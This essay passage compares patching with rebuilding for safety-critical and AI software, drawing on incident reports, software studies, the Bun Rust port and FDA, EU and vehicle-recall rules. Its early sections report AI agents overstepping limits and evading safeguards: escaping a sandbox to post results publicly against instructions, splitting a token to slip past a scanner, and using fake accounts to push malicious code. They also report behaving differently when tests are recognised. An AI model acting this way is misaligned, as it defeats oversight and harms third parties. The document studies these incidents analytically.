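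The company's experience gives this some support. After giving outside developers access to its models for two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse often came in different forms from those it had feared most. Theory alone would have led it to patch the wrong problems. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The concession matters because Yudkowsky expects patches to break when a more capable model replaces the one they were made for.

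### A model that got round the scanner

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of gradual deployment. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using it internally, it behaved in ways that pre-release tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

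Another case is close to Yudkowsky's description. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then took almost the same route, but split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it.

But this failure was visible, unlike the hidden kind Wentworth fears. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. A monitor that checks where a series of actions is leading is a class-level fix, since it doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick.

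OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all those they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a shared machine, which did no damage because it timed out. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

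Gradual deployment worked here, largely because access was limited and the mistakes did little harm. But OpenAI could not fully undo the GitHub post. Staff closed it quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The same delay would have been much more serious if the model had published patients' records.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious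 code.

In tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in only 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test of this kind. Each scenario gives the model a routine task, a faulty sandbox, and something outside that would help. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on Siren, gives more detail. The test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. It counts attempts to reach outside separately from use of what is there without reasonable permission:

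| Model | Used outside resources without reasonable permission |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Anthropic isn't sure why misuse fell, but its researchers think training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped. This uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether the improvement will carry over to a new kind of task or survive the next round of training.

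When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each action reduced misuse to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for five other models. The models mostly obeyed the written rule, whereas a system of the kind Yudkowsky describes would look for a way around it. This suggests that many of the attempts came from uncertainty about what the models were allowed to do.

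A model that improves on one measure may not improve on others. In a safety report, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The company didn't trace this to the work on sandboxes, so a patch may not have caused it, but a developer who measured only sandbox behaviour would have missed the problem.

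### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

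The difficulty is easiest to see in a formula:

rate in tests = (share recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

Suppose, hypothetically, that Mythos 5.2 had recognised 95 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it recognised the test, its rate would be 3.1 percent in both groups. If it misbehaved only when it didn't recognise the test, its rate in that group would be 3.1 ÷ 5, or 62 percent. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't show which was true. The usual limits on what a clean test record can prove apply only if the tests resemble real use.

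None of this shows that the training failed. Airline pilots know when they are in a simulator, and airlines still learn a lot from how they fly. Similarly, a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests without estimating how much that awareness changes its behaviour.

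XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. The sandbox results count somewhat against the view that the models behaved better only because they recognised the test, since a model trying to look well behaved would presumably not reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios, though it might regard looking around as harmless.

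Researchers could measure the effect by running more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and comparing the results. The institute did something similar when it replayed the incident with Mythos 5 and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. So Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have attacked because it believed nothing was real, though this result doesn't carry over to Mythos 5.2. Monitoring real work also helps, because a model has less reason to suspect a test. This is a good argument for limited deployment, as long as the monitor would notice the failure.

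### Guaranteed safe AI

Yudkowsky advises letting the system act only within a set of approved actions, rather than excluding bad actions from an ever-growing range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious redesign along these lines, defining a "guaranteed safe" system by three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

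The dosing program can show how the parts fit together. For a patient with failing kidneys who also takes the blocking drug, suppose that each route clears between 0.5 and 1.5 litres an hour, so the total is between 1 and 3. The specification forbids an average blood level more than 50 percent above the target, which is the level that 100 mg produces at a clearance of 10. The verifier checks the worst case:

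dose ÷ 1 ≤ 1.5 × (100 ÷ 10), so the dose can be at most 15 mg

The verifier would reject the 20 mg dose, which is right for a patient with a clearance of 2 litres an hour but gives twice the target level at a clearance of 1. The guarantee covers every patient within the range, including those nobody has seen. But a patient with a clearance of 3 now gets only half the target level. The more uncertainty the world model allows for, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

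A patch corrects the failures people have found, whereas this design blocks any action the verifier can't show to be safe. If the design worked for a general-purpose AI, developers wouldn't need to guess the next bad plan. The guarantee also wouldn't depend on observing the model's behaviour, so it wouldn't matter whether the model could detect a test.

An obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong. If it leaves out a third drug that affects clearance, the proof remains valid and the patient still gets an overdose. The two sources of risk add up:

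chance of harm ≤ chance of harm according to the world model + chance that the world model is wrong

A proof that a system causes harm in at most one case in a billion gives little assurance if there is a 1 percent chance that the model it relies on omits something important. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe. Errors can enter through its observations, memory or planning, lead to unsafe decisions, and persist when the model is updated.

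Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needs only enough detail for its specification. Where possible, it should overestimate the range of what might happen, as the clearance figures do. This is a good answer for a drug or an aircraft. The proofs about ACAS X worked this way, with stated assumptions about how the other aircraft would fly. The answer is much weaker for an AI that writes software or advises a government, because the AI's effects depend on other people's decisions.

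Writing the specification raises the same problem that the programmers in the happiness example could not solve. "Keep the blood level below 15" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "do no serious harm" as one. Supporters can choose narrower requirements, such as forbidding an agent to send data outside the hospital, but the guarantee then covers only the harms that someone thought to specify, which is less than was originally promised. Wentworth's fusion generator, for example, could meet its whole specification and still be convertible into a bomb.

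Progress has been uneven. Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. This helps with the verifier, but people still have to supply a specification and judge whether the world model is good enough.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models simple enough to analyse formally, and refine them as they work. It cites research on learned models with a measured error and on agents that improve their behaviour with a guarantee of safety. The paper presents combining these parts as a vision for future agents. In October 2026, Yu was still identifying which measurements researchers would need to connect a world model's behaviour in tests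 to safety in operation.

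## What fixes, rewrites and new approvals cost

A redesign that would be safer in principle can still be a poor choice if it takes ten years or introduces many new faults. Patches are quicker and cheaper, but some are faulty too. Most of the evidence on how often patches are faulty comes from ordinary software, where developers record every change.

### How often a fix is faulty

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes to released versions of Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. The rate was 39 percent for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once. Developers who had never worked on the files before made 27 percent of the faulty fixes, but we would need to know their share of all fixes to tell whether they do worse than others.

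A blog post on the study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), adds that almost half of the incorrect fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. It attributes incorrect fixes to tight deadlines and a narrow focus. Developers often don't check whether the same fix is needed elsewhere, and testers confirm that the fix works without looking much further. The post also quotes, without supporting data, an estimate by the software consultant Capers Jones that about 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20 percent in very complex and badly structured programs. If Jones is right, a patch to such a program is about three times as likely to introduce a defect, which is an argument for rebuilding.

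Some faulty fixes lead to further faulty fixes. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, traced 1,579 regressions in 57 versions of Linux to the changes that caused or repaired them. Of 1,542 repairs, 60 (about 4 percent) caused another regression. In one case, developers corrected a graphics fault on two families of Intel chips, and the correction made Linux get the amount of available memory wrong on an older family. The repair for the memory fault caused a third fault. The chain took 290 days to resolve, and one developer complained of "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Bugs in such chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

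The 4 percent is much lower than Yin and colleagues' figure because it excludes repairs that failed to work and damage that nobody traced to a repair. Practice may also have improved. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) reports that incomplete security fixes have become rarer and now happen only occasionally. They still take two to seven months to be discovered, and one common cause is that the superficial signs of a crash misled the developer.

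Even a modest rate of faulty patches matters when there are many patches. If each patch independently has a 15 percent chance of being faulty, a team that makes ten has about an 80 percent chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of making at least one faulty patch.

### The case against starting again

The usual objection to a rewrite is that it can lose undocumented corrections in the old code. The ACAS X team had to restore TCAS's limit on reversals, and the Go program built on a transformer lost an old correction for the flying dagger opening. A rewrite also introduces ordinary programming mistakes in code that no user has tested yet.

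The old system has to stay in use while the new one is under construction, and it keeps changing. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes how a nine-month rewrite usually goes. After nine months there are six left, because other developers have added features to the old version and the new one needs them too. With luck the team finishes in about 18 months, after persuading everyone to stop adding features for the last two. A simple formula gives the delay:

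actual time = planned time ÷ (1 − speed of new work ÷ speed of rewriting)

If new features arrive half as fast as the team can rewrite old ones, a nine-month rewrite takes 9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 18 months, and if they arrive just as fast, the team never catches up.

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration set out to replace its air traffic controllers' computers, software and displays in a programme called the Advanced Automation System. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The requirements were extreme, allowing the most critical functions only about three seconds of downtime a year, and the agency kept changing them. By 1994, according to US government auditors, the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion and the schedule had slipped by eight years or more. The agency cancelled much of the programme, having kept the old equipment running throughout.

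The agency then divided the work into smaller projects. By 2000, controllers of long-distance flights had new displays connected to the old central software, which the agency finished replacing in 2015. This resembles gradual replacement, in which a team replaces one part at a time and keeps its connections to the rest unchanged. The team can run the old and new parts on the same inputs, investigate every difference in their outputs, and go back to the old part if the new one fails. ACAS Xa similarly replaced the logic of TCAS and kept its displays and its messages to other aircraft.

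Gradual replacement avoids making the whole project depend on one delivery date, but it took the agency two more decades. It also works badly when the fault lies in how the parts connect. Carefully rewriting each agent would not have stopped the coordinator from pasting hostile text into another agent's instructions. Gradual replacement also requires temporary code to join old parts to new ones, and that code can stay in place after it is no longer needed.

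### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to release memory, released it twice or used it after releasing it, which kept causing leaks and crashes. The team had patched these one at a time. Moving to Rust, another language, would be a class-level fix because its compiler rejects much of the code that causes them.

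Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port Bun's 535,496 lines, with no other improvements in that time. He says they would never have done it. In May 2026 he ported the code in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude, which cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changed code and not the reasoning behind it. The first complete translation didn't compile. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through Bun's own tests until they all passed on every type of computer Bun supports. The tests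 make nearly 1.4 million checks on one of these types alone.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Bun's developers had put a step the program needed inside a safety check in the Zig code. Rust removes the equivalent check from the released version of a program, so the step was removed too. The developers' test builds kept the check and worked correctly.

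Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, compared with those 19. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it was already in wide use by July.

Sumner prefers to port everything at once, because a gradual port adds temporary code. That was reasonable when the whole job took 11 days, since the old version hardly had time to change. During a two-year rewrite, the old version can change a lot, which weakens the case for porting everything at once.

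### Writing code and showing that it is safe

Bun was large, but it was an easy case for a rewrite. Sumner wanted the new program to do what the old one did, so the old program's output was the right answer for almost any input. The tests were written in a third language and ran unchanged on both versions. Gergely's conditions for repeating this success include a very strong set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code.

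A safety-critical rebuild is usually meant to change the system's behaviour. Engineers designed ACAS X to give different advisories from TCAS, so its improvements would have failed any test that required the old advisories. Someone has to decide afresh what the right behaviour is, then show that the new system produces it in cases too rare to observe. The tests for Bun missed at least 19 faults, which is tolerable in a programming tool but might not be in a drug-dosing program.

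For systems with learned parts, the National Academies want the people who check the system to be separate from those who build it, and to set their own requirements for test data. They also want another team to collect that data. The copies of Claude that Sumner used as reviewers had separate instructions but were the same model as the copies that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. Some of the evidence can't exist before the system is in use. For example, a test of whether a system recognises unfamiliar objects depends on the test objects resembling those the system will meet later, and nobody can check that in advance.

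In an invented example, writing a new system costs $4 million and showing that it is safe costs $6 million. If AI makes the writing 20 times cheaper, the total falls from $10 million to $6.2 million. If the safety evidence takes two years to collect, the new system is still at least two years away.

AI also reduces the work of producing evidence. It can write tests and computer-checked proofs, and since the port, an automatic program has run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times to look for faults. But AI can't shorten the wait for patients with a rare combination of conditions. ACAS X took nine years to go from the start of formal research to a finished standard, and writing code took up only part of that time.

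### Planned changes to medical software

Approval rules add more to the cost of some changes than others. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every few months would spend much of its time waiting for approval.

The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts, according to FDA slides:

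- a description of the intended modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them
- an assessment of their effects

A plan is optional, but once the FDA has authorised one, it counts as part of the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, according to the legal site Mondaq.

The dosing program's makers could ask for permission to update its clearance figures every year from new patient data. Their plan would state how much data they need, which stored patient cases they must retest, and how large an error would stop the release. With permission, they could release each year's figures without a new submission. They would still need a new submission to offer the program for children, which the plan didn't mention, or to replace its multipliers with a calculation from clearance, because that could change the dose for many patients.

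This favours small changes, or more precisely changes a company can foresee, such as retraining a model. A company can hardly describe in advance a rebuild to fix a fault it hasn't found.

Small changes can add up to an unreviewed redesign if each is compared with the previous release rather than with the version the FDA reviewed. Suppose a plan lets each update miss at most one percentage point more dangerous doses than the version it is compared with. Ten updates could then add up to ten points under the first comparison, but only one under the second. For software changes outside a plan, under FDA guidance, manufacturers should compare with the version the agency last cleared and consider changes both individually and together. This is a good safeguard against gradual drift, but manufacturers make the comparison themselves and can decide that no submission is needed.

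### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

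These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Under this definition, as under the FDA's plans, whether the provider foresaw a change matters more than how small it is. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and so how many later changes will need another. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a program that ranks job applicants. It asks whether retraining the program on the last twelve months of applications is a substantial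 change if accuracy shifts slightly between groups of people. Lowering the score needed for the shortlist raises the same question, although no code or training data changes. CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

Whoever makes a substantial modification may take on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that buys a dosing program and adapts it for children could become responsible for the whole assessment, which is a strong reason to leave redesign to the manufacturer.

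CERRE also describes how an approved change to one system can disturb others. A hospital uses four systems from different companies. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses the same estimate to set the alarms that warn of decline after the operation. The fourth allocates beds. The company that makes the first system then updates its model as planned, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

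Suppose that an 80-year-old's estimated risk falls from 12 to 8 percent, and that the alarm system uses looser limits for anyone below 10 percent. The alarm system will now wait longer before warning a nurse. Its maker tested it when such patients still had the strict limits, and nobody has changed it since. Each company has followed the rules, yet the hospital's system as a whole behaves in a way that no one has assessed. Comparing each product with its first assessment doesn't prevent this, because the change comes from how the products interact.

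### Recalls of vehicle software

US federal law doesn't require car software to be approved before release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a remedy free of charge. The remedy can be a software update sent over the mobile network. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the update first, but it can investigate whether it worked, as it is doing with Waymo's school-bus fix.

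Sending an update doesn't remove the duty to file a recall. After several Tesla cars hit parked emergency vehicles, the company sent an update in September 2021 to help its cars better detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. The next month, NHTSA wrote to Tesla to ask why it hadn't filed a recall.

The recall rules favour narrow repairs, because a company must remedy the defect it reported but need not look for related ones. But they put no special burden on a rebuild. Waymo could change how its software predicts other road users across most of its fleet without asking NHTSA, and Waymo learned of the school-bus fault only afterwards. A single large update or many small ones can therefore amount to a redesign that no federal regulator has reviewed. States can add their own conditions, as California did on its freeways.

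Advance approval slows the rebuild of a medical system, so patients stay exposed to the old faults for longer. If regulators act only after a vehicle system is released, good and bad rebuilds can both reach the road quickly.

### An expected-cost comparison

The costs of a patch and a rebuild can be compared in money if someone is willing to put a price on harm. All figures in this example are invented.

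A dosing program used in many hospitals causes one harmful error a month, and each error costs $100,000 in treatment and compensation. The makers can patch the program within a month. The patch halves the errors and falls within an approved change plan, so writing and revalidating it costs only $120,000. There is a 15 percent chance that the patch is faulty and causes two extra errors before anyone corrects it, so the expected number of extra errors per patch is 0.3.

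A rebuild would remove 90 percent of the errors but take two years. It would cost $500,000 to write and $1.5 million to revalidate and get approved. Its new faults would cause three errors before the makers fixed them. The makers can also patch the program now and replace it when the rebuild is ready.

| | Patch only | Rebuild only | Patch, then rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first two years | 12.5 | 24 | 12.5 |
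| Errors in the next three years | 18 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Errors from new faults | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Total errors over five years | 30.8 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Cost of errors | $3.08m | $3.06m | $1.94m |
| Writing, revalidation and approval | $0.12m | $2.00m | $2.12m |
| **Total cost over five years** | **$3.20m** | **$5.06m** | **$4.06m** |
| **Total cost over ten years** | **$6.20m** | **$5.66m** | **$4.66m** |

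Over five years, the rebuild alone prevents almost no more errors than the patch, because patients spend two of those years with the unpatched program. Patching first removes most of that disadvantage. The patch alone is cheapest over five years, while doing both is cheapest over ten. Once the makers have patched the program, a rebuild is worth its cost when:

errors avoided per year × years in use × cost per error > cost of the rebuild + cost of its new faults

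Each year, the rebuild avoids 4.8 more errors than the patch, which is worth $480,000. It has to recover $2.3 million, which takes about 4.8 years of use, or nearly seven years from the start of the work.

If AI cuts the cost of writing the rebuild from $500,000 to $25,000, patching and rebuilding together cost $3.59 million over five years, still more than patching alone. If the rebuild is also ready in one year instead of two, the total falls to $3.11 million and doing both becomes the cheapest choice. Most of the year saved would have to come from shorter testing and approval.

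In the table, spending an extra $2 million prevents 11.4 harmful errors over five years, or about $175,000 per error. A hospital can use this figure without putting a price on a patient's injury.

The least certain number is the share of errors the rebuild will remove, and that estimate usually comes from the people who want to build it. If the rebuild removes 70 percent of errors instead of 90, patching and rebuilding together cost $6.58 million over ten years, and the makers would have done better to stay with the patch alone.
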